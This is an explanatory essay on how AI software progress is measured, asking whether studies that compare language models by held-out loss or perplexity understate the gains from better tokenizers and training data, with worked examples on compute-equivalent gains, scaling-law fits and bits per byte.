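# Why perplexity-based ablations may understate the benefits of better tokenizers and training data

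## How progress in language models is measured, and what the question is

Algorithmic progress in language models is the fall over time in the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. Two laboratories can use the same amount of computing power and end up with very different models because one has a better network design, training procedure or training text. Because better data counts as well as better algorithms, some researchers prefer the term "software progress", which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, uses in its newsletter. Forecasters care about the rate because fast progress would let laboratories reach a given capability sooner and with less hardware, and because it affects whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a feedback loop of accelerating improvement.

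To measure progress in language models, researchers must first decide what makes two models equally good. Many compare how well the models predict text they did not train on, scoring each model by how much probability it gave to the words that came next. This score is easy to compute, but it is harder to interpret when the models have different tokenizers (the procedures that cut text into units before a model reads it) or learned from different text. The question is whether studies that rely on this score understate what better tokenizers and training data have contributed to progress.

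### Language models and tokens

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, the model picks one of these words, adds it to the end and predicts again. It answers questions the same way. If the text asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with a cue for an answer, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin".

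A large language model makes these predictions with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network predicts each next word in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next words more probable. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this process takes.

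Language models read and predict tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In a 2025 draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin give two reasons for not using whole words as the units. New words keep turning up however much text one collects, so no fixed list of words is complete, and languages such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not mark where one word ends and the next begins. The tokenizer is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. A developer chooses the tokenizer before pretraining and cannot easily change it afterwards, because the model's parameters are tied to the tokenizer's list of tokens.

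The standard way to build a tokenizer is byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich et al., 2015) adapted to split words. It starts from single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text into a new symbol, and repeats this until the list of symbols reaches the size the developer wants. In a sample consisting of the words "cat", "cat", "cats" and "mat", the most frequent pair is "a" followed by "t", which occurs four times, so the first merge creates "at". The second merge joins "c" and "at" into "cat". The tokenizer then splits "cats" into "cat" and "s", and it can split "mats", which is not in the sample, into "m", "at" and "s".

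*Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* (Bostrom and Durrett, 2020) shows how two tokenizers split the word "nanotechnology" differently. Byte-pair encoding splits it into five pieces (n, an, ote, chn, ology). Another method, which starts with a large set of candidate pieces and removes the less useful ones, splits it into two (nano, technology). A model therefore has to make five predictions to get through the word with the first tokenizer, but only two with the second.

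### Held-out loss and perplexity

Researchers measure prediction on held-out text, which means text that the model did not see in training. A model could otherwise score well by memorising. At each token they look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and take the negative logarithm of it. The result is small when the model expected the token and large when it did not. In the example above, if the next word turns out to be "all", with its probability of 0.44, the model incurs a loss of 0.82; if it turns out to be "that", with 0.08, the loss is 2.53. The average over all the tokens of the text is the held-out loss, which many papers call validation loss. For a text of $t$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$ it is

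$$L = -\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the same quantity:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the total loss is ln 256, or 5.55, and the average loss per token is 1.39. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Because perplexity rises and falls with the average loss, the two always rank models in the same order on a given text, so conclusions about one as a measure also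 apply to the other.

The formula sums over tokens and divides by the number of tokens, $t$, so the tokenizer directly affects the result. Hugging Face warns users of its software library about this in *Perplexity of fixed-length models*. The same model also usually gets a lower perplexity on the same passage when it has more preceding text as context at each step, so a fair comparison has to fix the amount of context as well.

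### Corpora, benchmarks and ablations

A corpus is a body of text that researchers use for training or testing. Developers of openly documented models start mainly from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's series of snapshots of the web, and add sources such as Wikipedia and books. The raw crawl contains menus, advertisements and many copies of the same document. Data curation turns this material into a better training corpus by extracting the text from the pages, removing duplicates, filtering out poor material, and choosing the proportions of each source.

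A benchmark is a set of tasks with scored answers. Many developers report MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas, including medicine, law and computer science. Others consist of arithmetic word problems or competition mathematics. The usual score is the percentage of correct answers. Held-out loss, by contrast, reflects any increase in the probability that a model assigns to the correct token, in any kind of text, whether or not anyone would ask the model about it.

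An ablation is an experiment that changes or removes one part of a training setup and measures the effect. The parts include the network's architecture, the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters) and the schedule that sets the size of the updates. These and similar choices make up the model recipe, which excludes the tokenizer, the data and the amount of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues run ablations that vary one component at a time, such as the optimizer, and measure how much compute each version needs to reach a fixed loss on held-out text.

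### Compute-equivalent gain

That comparison yields a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed to reach a given score. If the old method reaches some score with compute $C$ and the new method needs only $C/f$, the gain is $f$. This unit puts very different improvements on one scale. We can't directly compare the value of ten more points on a mathematics benchmark with that of a ten per cent fall in perplexity, but we can ask how much extra compute it would have taken to produce each.

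In an example with invented figures, an experimenter trains models of several sizes with an old method and a new one, and records how much compute each method needs to reach three levels of held-out loss.

| Held-out loss to match | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 3.0 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| 2.6 | 1,000 | 125 | 8 |

The new method needs 25 units of compute to reach a loss of 3.0, and the old method needs 100, so the gain is 4. At a loss of 2.6, the gain between the same two methods is 8. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the amount of compute. A single number would fully describe this improvement if the gain were 4 in every row, but because the gain varies, a report that "the new method is four times as efficient" is incomplete without the loss at which the gain was measured.

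Papers also differ in where they start the comparison. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compare performance with and without the improvement at the same compute $C$, then estimate the larger compute $C'$ that the old method would need to catch up. They define the gain as $C'/C$. They ran no experiments of their own and applied this definition to results from other papers. Gundlach and colleagues start with the old method at $C$ and estimate how much less compute the new one needs. The two procedures agree if the gain is constant across compute levels, but in the example it is not. If both start from 100 units, Gundlach's procedure gives a gain of 4, as in the middle row. In Davidson's procedure, the new model trained on 100 units has a loss of about 2.65, interpolating between the rows. The old method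 would need about 730 units to match that loss, so the gain is about 7.

The calculation also assumes that each model makes the best use of its compute. Davidson and colleagues require this because a badly tuned old model would need more compute than necessary, which would make the new method look better than it is. Sometimes the calculation has no answer, because the old method stops improving before it reaches the score and no finite amount of compute will match the new one.

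The measured gain depends on the choice of metric as well as the choice of score. Suppose the experimenter compares the same two methods by accuracy on arithmetic problems, and the new one needs 10 units of compute to equal the old one's accuracy at 100. The gain is then 10, whereas matching on loss gave 4. Both figures are correct, because an improvement can help more with some tasks than with others. Davidson and colleagues therefore caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute.

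### How an ablation based on loss can miss a gain

An ablation scored by held-out loss can miss the benefit of a better tokenizer or corpus in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

The simplest reason an ablation study can understate a component's benefit is that nobody tests the component. To isolate the effect of an optimizer, experimenters sensibly hold everything else constant, including the tokenizer and the corpus. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, train every model on C4, a corpus of web text, with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The gains they measure therefore exclude any from better tokenizers or data, and multiplying those gains together to estimate total progress assumes that tokenizers and data contributed nothing. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this gap and look to other papers for estimates. Closing it requires experiments that vary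 the tokenizer and the data.

An experimenter who runs such an ablation may end up comparing losses that do not measure the same thing. If two models use different tokenizers, the held-out loss of one might be an average over a million predictions and that of the other an average over 800,000 on the same text. The second model has to account for more text with each prediction, so its loss per token can be higher even if it predicts the text as a whole slightly better. Losses can also mislead when the models are trained on different corpora and each is tested on held-out text from its own. Near-identical product listings are easier to predict than varied essays, so a developer who removes the listings from a corpus may see the loss go up even though the model has improved. Experimenters can avoid both problems by testing the models on the same text and using a unit that does not depend on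 the tokenizer, such as bits per byte, which is the total loss on a text in bits divided by its length in bytes.

Even comparable numbers can mislead if the test text does not reflect the abilities that people care about. Held-out loss gives every token the same weight. In a test set of ordinary web pages, for example, one token in a hundred might depend on knowing a fact or doing a sum. If a better training corpus lowers the loss on those tokens by 1, the model gives the right token about 2.7 times the probability it did before. This is a large improvement for a system that people use to answer questions, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.01. If the new corpus also contains fewer advertisements, and the loss on all the other tokens, including those in advertisements, rises by 0.02, the average loss rises. The new corpus then looks worse in the ablation, even though the model would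 score higher on a benchmark of factual questions. Converting the loss to different units does not fix this, so the experimenter needs a different test, usually a benchmark.

Loss-based studies may therefore understate the benefits of better tokenizers and data, but experiments are needed to test whether they do and by how much. The same mechanisms can also produce errors in the other direction. A component that nobody tested may have contributed little. A tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces can lower the loss per token without improving prediction. A developer who tests on text that happens to resemble the new corpus will overestimate the benefit of that corpus. Benchmarks can also mislead because, as Epoch AI notes in discussing estimates of software progress, developers can tune models to do well on particular tests without an equal improvement in real use. If a new corpus shows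 a larger gain on a benchmark than on held-out loss, the model may have acquired an ability that the average loss over tokens concealed, or the corpus may have contained more material like the test.

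## Estimates of progress that rest on held-out loss

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations to explain an earlier estimate of total progress, published in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That paper used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. It measured performance by perplexity on held-out text, so the estimate and the ablations depend on the same kind of measure.

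### The trend in published perplexities

Ho and colleagues took most of the evaluations from about 200 papers and ran 25 themselves. The test sets were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. The analysis needed each model's perplexity per token, publication date, number of parameters and training set size, which were all available for 231 of more than 400 models. Variants of the same model tend to be similar, so including many of them would make the result look more certain than it is. The main analysis therefore used at most three models per paper, which excluded about 50 more.

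Over the same years, developers also spent far more on compute, so a simple plot of perplexity against time would mix the two causes. To separate them, Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learned from. The version they used, from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

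where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect model because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms shrink as the network or the training set grows. Ho and colleagues then replaced $N$ and $D$ with "effective" quantities that grow with the publication date $Y$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}.$$

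Under this assumption, a model from 2020 performs like a larger model from the reference year $Y_0$ that had more text to learn from. Fitting the equation to the models in the main analysis gives the two growth rates. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so the doubling times for effective parameters ($T_N$) and effective data ($T_D$) combine into one for effective compute:

$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}.$$

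For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. The real compute a developer needs to reach the same loss would then halve every 8 months.

The estimated halving time depends on the form of the equation. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 specifications and compared them by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred specification gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.3 to 11.3. The headline figure of about 8 months comes from pooling the specifications, which gives a median of 7.5 months and an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. Epoch AI reported a narrower interval of 5 to 14 months in its summary of an earlier version of the study. It also warned there that the method cannot reliably estimate the effect of any single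 innovation, and that compute and algorithms improved together for most of the period, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

The study's most quoted number is a gain of about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023, which Ho and colleagues calculate by compounding a halving time of 7.5 months over nine years. They call this a naive extrapolation, and they never observed a gain of even 10,000× in their data. The total is also very sensitive to the halving time. Nine years would give more than 200,000× at the preferred 6.1 months, and 28× at 22.5 months, the slow end of the pooled interval.

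### Vocabulary and training data in the trend

The main specification has no term for the tokenizer. Each test set has its own constants $A$ and $B$, which account for differences in how hard the texts are to predict and in the vocabularies researchers customarily use, from about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank to about 268,000 for WikiText-103. Most models evaluated on the same test set have similar vocabularies. When Ho and colleagues added a term for vocabulary size as a check, the halving time was again about 8 months. Differences between tokenizers therefore probably do not distort the trend much. However, because the vocabularies are similar, the dataset provides little evidence about how much a better tokenizer helps.

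Where tokenizers did change, the error could inflate estimates of progress. In an otherwise unchanged network from before GPT-2, switching from whole words to parts of words cut perplexity per token by about 30 per cent. If models made this switch around the time of the first GPT models, the trend would show a sudden algorithmic improvement, even if part of it came only from dividing the loss among more tokens.

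Training data enters the equation only as a number of tokens. Suppose two developers train identical networks on equal amounts of text, one in 2016 and the other in 2022, and the second uses a cleaner corpus. If the second model has a lower loss on WikiText, the fit attributes the difference to the date and counts it as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether developers came to need less data because the text improved or because the algorithms made better use of it. But if the cleaner corpus makes the second model better at arithmetic and no better at predicting Wikipedia articles, its WikiText loss is no lower and the estimated trend leaves out the improvement.

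A corpus can also lower the loss a great deal just by resembling the test data. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a training set of fixed size reduced perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 per cent, so this one change in the data had the same effect as three to four years of progress. The trend is therefore sensitive to some changes in training data, and may overstate the benefit of those that make the corpus more like an encyclopedia.

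### Ablations with one tokenizer and one corpus

Fitting a trend cannot show which innovations produced it, so Gundlach and colleagues turned to experiments. They first published their results in November 2025 and later revised them. The figures below come from the revised version unless the text attributes them to the first.

The experiments compare two neural network designs. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models until about 2017, reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. A Transformer, the design that replaced it, relates each token directly to the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues built a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters from components that are now standard, then put back older components one at a time, keeping C4 and the GPT-2 tokenizer throughout. Each version had to reach a loss of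 5.3, which corresponds to a perplexity of 200, so a model that just reaches the threshold is still a poor predictor of text.

Most of the changes made little difference. The largest gain within the Transformer, a 1.87× improvement in efficiency, came from moving normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range) from after each block's main computation to before it. Replacing stochastic gradient descent, a simple optimizer, with the now standard AdamW gave a gain of 1.67×. Three schedules for reducing the size of the updates during training differed by less than 5 per cent.

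Going from an LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a gain of 7.9×, while multiplying the gains from the single ablations would have given 21.7×. Multiplication overstates the total because the components depend on one another. A single ablation puts one old part into an otherwise modern network, where it may work worse than it did in its original network.

Multiplying the gains from separate ablations can overstate the combined gain. Suppose a modern network needs 100 units of compute to reach some loss, and 200 units if either component A or component B alone is replaced with an old version. Each ablation shows a gain of 2, and their product is 4. But if the two old components work well together, a network with both might need only 250 units, so the combined gain from the two modern components is 2.5. The product is too high because each ablation includes the extra compute caused by the mismatch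 between an old component and a modern one, and multiplying counts that extra compute twice.

The size of this effect depends on how the experimenters measure the gain. Gundlach and colleagues fitted lines through the results of networks of several sizes, which gave the 7.9× gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer. By the same method, the changes within the Transformer have a combined gain of 1.33×, while the product of their individual gains is 3.55×. If they had used the training curves of individual networks instead, the gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer would have been 5.9×, and the combined gain within the Transformer would have been 2.7×, much closer to the product.

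This result counts against the idea that ablations understate progress. Someone who measures each improvement separately and multiplies the gains may overestimate the total even while leaving out tokenizers and data. Multiplying in a factor for a better tokenizer and another for a better corpus would fix the omission only if an experiment showed that those gains remain just as large when combined with the other improvements.

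### Gains that grow with compute

A combined gain of 7.9× is a tiny fraction of 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some innovations save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so they trained the same designs at a range of sizes. The first version of their paper describes Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11.2 million, with each design tuned equally.

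To each design they fitted a curve of the form

$$L - E = a\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is training compute and $E$, the irreducible loss, is 1.9. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Give the LSTM the constants $a_L$ and $\alpha_L$, and the Transformer $a_T$ and $\alpha_T$. If a Transformer trained with compute $C$ and a more expensive LSTM reach the same loss, the ratio of their compute is

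$$\text{gain}(C) = \left(\frac{a_L}{a_T}\right)^{1/\alpha_L} C^{\,\alpha_T/\alpha_L - 1}.$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If the Transformer's exponent is larger, the gain grows with compute.

In the experiments, the Transformer had a larger exponent than the LSTM. In the first version, its advantage rose from 6.28× at a loss of 5.3 to 26× at a loss of 4.4. The exponent was nearly the same for the modern Transformer and an older variant with four components reverted to earlier forms, and for Transformers trained with the two optimizers. Most of the smaller innovations therefore seem to give a fixed saving, whereas the switch from LSTMs to Transformers became more valuable as developers spent more on training.

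A second scale-dependent gain came from mathematical analysis. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute for larger networks and comparatively little for more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that network size and training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to test it. Assuming the 2022 loss equation is correct, Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the earlier rule wastes. At large scales, the waste grows with the compute budget, but it stays below a factor of 10 for most of the range developers have used.

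Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to about $10^{22}$ operations, the compute of a leading model in 2023. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and about 40 training tokens per parameter, or roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations by the $6ND$ rule. The extrapolation therefore covers nearly five orders of magnitude, and a small error in either exponent would change the result greatly. A poorly tuned LSTM would also inflate the gain, and they found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs. Switching off dropout, a technique against overfitting that LSTM developers routinely used on small datasets, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The researchers leave open the possibility that better settings would narrow the gap with the Transformer.

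Because the gain depends on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the reference model. In the first version, the gain of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the compute of leading models grew each year. The gain of the same Transformers over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at a factor of about 2. All the large totals in the study use the LSTM as the reference.

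### The accounting

Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the tokenizer because perplexity depends on the tokenizer, which makes it a poor way to compare tokenizers. Instead, they cited Ali and colleagues, who reported that an inefficient tokenizer can raise the cost of training by 68 per cent. They left this figure out of their main totals because it is uncertain and few standardised comparisons of historical tokenizers exist. They left out training data for a similar reason, since perplexity is relative to a dataset. To estimate the effect of data, they relied on a comparison by Li and colleagues, in which most of the common web corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, although a 10× gain was claimed for the best new corpus. They also note a common view that the choice of dataset affects the exponent of the scaling law. If it does, the value of better data changes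 with compute, and a single factor cannot describe it.

They did include both factors in a rough total for small training runs, to see how much of the 22,000× they could explain without any scale-dependence. To the 7.9× they added a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which divide a network into parts and use only a few of them for each token, a factor of 3 for data and one of 1.6 for tokenizers:

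$$7.9 \times 2 \times 3 \times 1.6 \approx 76.$$

This leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained. For leading models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the small-scale gains with extrapolated ones, omitted the factors for data and tokenizers, and got a total of 3,360×. Dividing 22,000 by 3,360 leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Tested changes, at small scale | 6.28× | 7.9× |
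| The same with literature estimates for mixture of experts, data and tokenizers | 60.3× | 75.8× |
| Left unexplained at small scale | about 365× | about 290× |
| Total extrapolated to 2023, without data or tokenizers | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Left unexplained in 2023 | 3.18× | 6.5× |

The extrapolated totals in the two versions differ by a factor of 2, which is small compared with the uncertainty, since a sensitivity analysis in the revised version gives totals between 485× and 35,860×. In their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues still give the older figure of 6,930× and attribute close to 90 per cent of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to innovations that depend on scale. In the revised paper's abstract, they claim only that the known innovations account for the majority of the gains.

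### What the leftover factor can show

Data and tokenizers may have contributed more than the leftover suggests. If all progress amounts to 22,000× and the model recipe explains 3,360× of it, treating the leftover as a limit would mean that better tokenizers and data together added at most 6.5×. The first version comes close to suggesting this reading, since it names data selection and tokenizer advances among the possible sources of its 3.18×, alongside a long tail of innovations that the study did not capture.

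The argument fails if the 22,000× omits much of the benefit of better data. Suppose improvements in the recipe cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,000, whether models are scored by loss or by benchmarks. Suppose also that better training text cuts the compute needed to answer benchmark questions by a factor of 20, but cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss on Wikipedia articles by only a factor of 2. An estimate like that of Ho and colleagues would put total progress at 6,000×. Dividing by the recipe's 3,000× leaves 2×, which is correct for loss on Wikipedia but doesn't limit the gain on benchmark questions, which is 20× in this example.

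A commenter in an online discussion of the first version wrote that the paper's figures, taken at face value, would imply that data had contributed at most a factor of 3 in eleven years. The commenter objected that the experiments measured loss on a pretraining corpus, while better data seems especially likely to help with the tasks people later give to models. The 22,000× figure is also based on loss, so it too might owe little to better data. One of the paper's co-authors replied that the paper does not claim that data must fill the remaining gap or that data explains broader improvements in capability. The co-author agreed that the link between loss and task performance is poorly understood. In the co-author's personal view, the results are not evidence that better data is the main cause of progress, and many specific changes had produced specific new abilities that are hard to add up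 in one unit.

The objection removes the upper limit but does not show that the missing contribution is large. Adding Wikipedia to a training corpus reduced perplexity on WikiText by about a third, so a loss-based trend can respond strongly to better data. How much the trend misses depends on which improvements developers made to their corpora between 2014 and 2023, and on how much those improvements helped models predict encyclopedia articles and newspaper text. Neither study measured this.

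The leftover is too uncertain to serve as a limit, even as a statement about loss alone. It is the ratio of two extrapolations from different test texts, since Ho and colleagues used WikiText and Penn Treebank while Gundlach and colleagues used C4. In the sensitivity analysis, it ranges from 0.6× to 45×, and a value below 1 would mean that the recipe explains more progress than took place. The 22,000× also covers the nine years from 2014, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compare it with gains since 2012. Eleven years at a halving time of 8 months would give about 93,000× and raise the leftover to 28×.

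Multiplying the extrapolated 3,360× by the literature's 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenizers gives about 16,000×, which would leave only 1.4× of the 22,000× unexplained. But this calculation mixes two measures of performance, because the data factor comes from benchmark scores and the 22,000× total comes from loss. It also assumes that the gains multiply in full, which they did not when Gundlach and colleagues tested the components of the recipe together.

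## What held-out loss can and cannot compare

Gundlach and colleagues left tokenizers and training data out of their experiments, and the two cause different problems for held-out loss. Loss is hard to compare across tokenizers mainly because they split text into different units, and measuring it in bits per byte solves most of that problem. Training data is harder to compare because a corpus affects which kinds of text a model predicts well, so the ranking of two corpora can change with the test text, whatever the unit.

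### From loss per token to bits per byte

Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of English text, in which an ordinary letter takes up one byte. Model A's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens, and model B's splits it into 200. The losses are in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
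| Loss per token, in nats | 2.80 | 3.40 |
| Perplexity | 16.4 | 30.0 |
| Total loss, in nats | 700 | 680 |
| Total loss, in bits | 1,010 | 981 |
| Bits per byte | 1.01 | 0.98 |

B predicts this text better than A, even though its perplexity is nearly double. Its total loss is 20 nats lower, so it assigned the whole passage about 485 million times the probability that A did. B's perplexity is higher because each of its predictions covers five bytes of text on average, compared with four for A.

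The total loss is comparable because it depends only on the probability of the whole text. A model assigns that probability by multiplying its predictions together:

$$P(\text{text}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into the sum of the token losses, so the total loss is $-\ln P(\text{text})$, however many factors the product had. Dividing by the number of bytes, $b$, and by $\ln 2$ to convert nats into bits gives

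$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{b} = \frac{t}{b} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2},$$

where $L$ is the loss per token. For A this is 0.25 × 2.80 / 0.693, or 1.01, and for B it is 0.20 × 3.40 / 0.693, or 0.98. Because B uses a fifth fewer tokens, its loss per token could be as high as 3.50, a perplexity of 33, before it fell behind A.

The unit also measures how far a model's predictions could compress the text. A compression program that used B's predictions could store the 1,000 bytes in about 981 bits, or 123 bytes. Any other unit that belongs to the text works too. Claude Shannon measured the predictability of English in bits per letter in 1951, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists perplexity per word and perplexity per byte as alternatives. On a given text, these measures rank models in the same order because they divide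 the same total loss by different constants.

*Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well language models predict text, recommends giving all the models in an experiment the same vocabulary where possible, and using bits per byte where the tokenizers differ. An experimenter who tests tokenizers has to use bits per byte, because the vocabulary can't be kept the same as it can in a test of optimizers.

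*Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) warns against using even word-level perplexity or bits per character to compare network designs that have different vocabularies. A better vocabulary can lower both scores, and readers might credit the network design with the improvement. The paper proposes treating the tokenizer as part of the model. On that view, A and B can be fairly compared as complete systems, but the comparison shows how much of the difference comes from the tokenizer only if everything else about the systems is the same.

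### The head start of an untrained model

Many papers describe bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, dispute this with models that have learned nothing. An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, each prediction costs $\log_2 V$ bits, so the score is

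$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{t}{b} \times \log_2 V.$$

A larger vocabulary raises an untrained model's loss per token but reduces the number of tokens, and the two effects do not cancel. With byte-pair encoding on English web text, the untrained loss falls from 8 bits per byte, when every byte is its own token, to 3.24 at a vocabulary of about 24,000, then climbs to 3.93 at about a million. The vocabulary size that gives the lowest loss varies with the text, from 504 for Hindi to about 117,000 for Russian. The tokenization method also matters. Two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each, one of which allows tokens to span several words, differ by 0.88 bits per byte.

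These differences arise because developers build byte-pair tokenizers from data. Common sequences such as "the" become single tokens, so even a model that picks tokens at random produces common words more often than one that picks bytes at random. A tokenizer that cut text into fixed-length blocks, with every possible block in its vocabulary, would not have this advantage. An untrained model using it would score 8 bits per byte, whatever the block length.

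Schaeffer and Koyejo go on to prove that no measure can have all of three attractive properties:

- With the tokenizer fixed, only a model whose predictions match the true distribution of text gets the best expected score.
- Two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models get the same score with every tokenizer.

The proof uses two untrained systems, X and Y, whose tokenizers lead them to make different predictions, and text that follows X's predictions exactly. Some model with X's tokenizer could copy all of Y's predictions. X must score better than this copy by the first property, and the copy must score the same as Y by the second. X therefore scores better than Y, which contradicts the third property.

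Bits per byte lacks the third property. That seems the right property to give up when measuring algorithmic progress, since a developer who gets better predictions from a tokenizer has made real progress, even if the improvement came before training. The result is also weak evidence of how large the advantage is in practice, because any trained model soon learns which tokens are common, and a difference of 0.88 bits per byte between untrained models may not persist after that.

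Another measure lacks the second property instead. In 2020, Roh and colleagues proposed comparing each model with a very simple one based only on how often each token occurs. Tao and colleagues used a version of this measure in 2024 to study vocabulary size, and reported a correlation of 0.989 between it and bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo re-examined the 56 data points behind that figure. The models ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, excluding vocabulary parameters, and larger models did better on both measures, which was enough to produce a high correlation. With the average for each model size subtracted, the correlation fell to 0.057.

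The best vocabulary size also depended on the measure. The largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens, had the lowest bits per character at every model size, while the alternative measure was lowest somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens. The alternative is still a loss per token, so it partly brings back the problem that bits per byte was meant to solve. Correlations that pool models of many sizes can also mislead, because two measures can rank models by size almost identically and still rank tokenizers differently.

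### Many tokenizations of one text

In the calculation of bits per byte above, a text has only one tokenization. Usually it has many. If the vocabulary consists of "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ca" and "cab", a model can produce the word "cab" as a single token, as "c" and "ab", as "ca" and "b", or letter by letter. The tokenizer always chooses the same one of these, and the standard calculation counts only the probability of that sequence. The full probability of the text, its marginal likelihood, is the sum over every sequence $T$ of tokens that spells it out:

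$$P(\text{text}) = \sum_{T} P(T).$$

The standard calculation omits only positive terms, so it always slightly overstates the loss. The number of terms grows exponentially with the length of the text, so researchers have to estimate the sum from a sample.

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, did this for models they had trained on news. On held-out English news, perplexity per word fell only from 22.62 to 22.56. On scientific abstracts, which were unlike the training text, it fell from 179 by up to 1.9 per cent. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, extended the method to other kinds of tokenizer and applied it to GPT-2 and to BLOOM, a multilingual model. In most cases the correction was below 0.5 per cent of the loss. The largest corrections were for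 GPT-2, at 1.6 per cent on tweets and 2 per cent on transcribed speeches. Long and rare words account for at least part of the gap. For about nine in ten words in a Wikipedia sample, GPT-2 assigned more than 99.9 per cent of the probability to the default tokenization.

The two studies report percentages in different units. A fall of 1.9 per cent from a perplexity of 179 is a fall of only about 0.4 per cent in the loss, so the largest correction in either study is the 2 per cent for transcribed speeches. In the example above, A's total loss is 2.9 per cent higher than B's, so B would still have the lower loss even if A received the largest correction and B received none.

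The omission can still cause a slight bias. *Paloma* notes that a model with more ways to write the same text is at a disadvantage if it spreads some probability over them. *RITA* (2022), a study of models that generate protein sequences, makes the same point about vocabularies that can represent one sequence in several ways. Since larger vocabularies usually offer more alternatives, the standard calculation probably understates their benefit a little.

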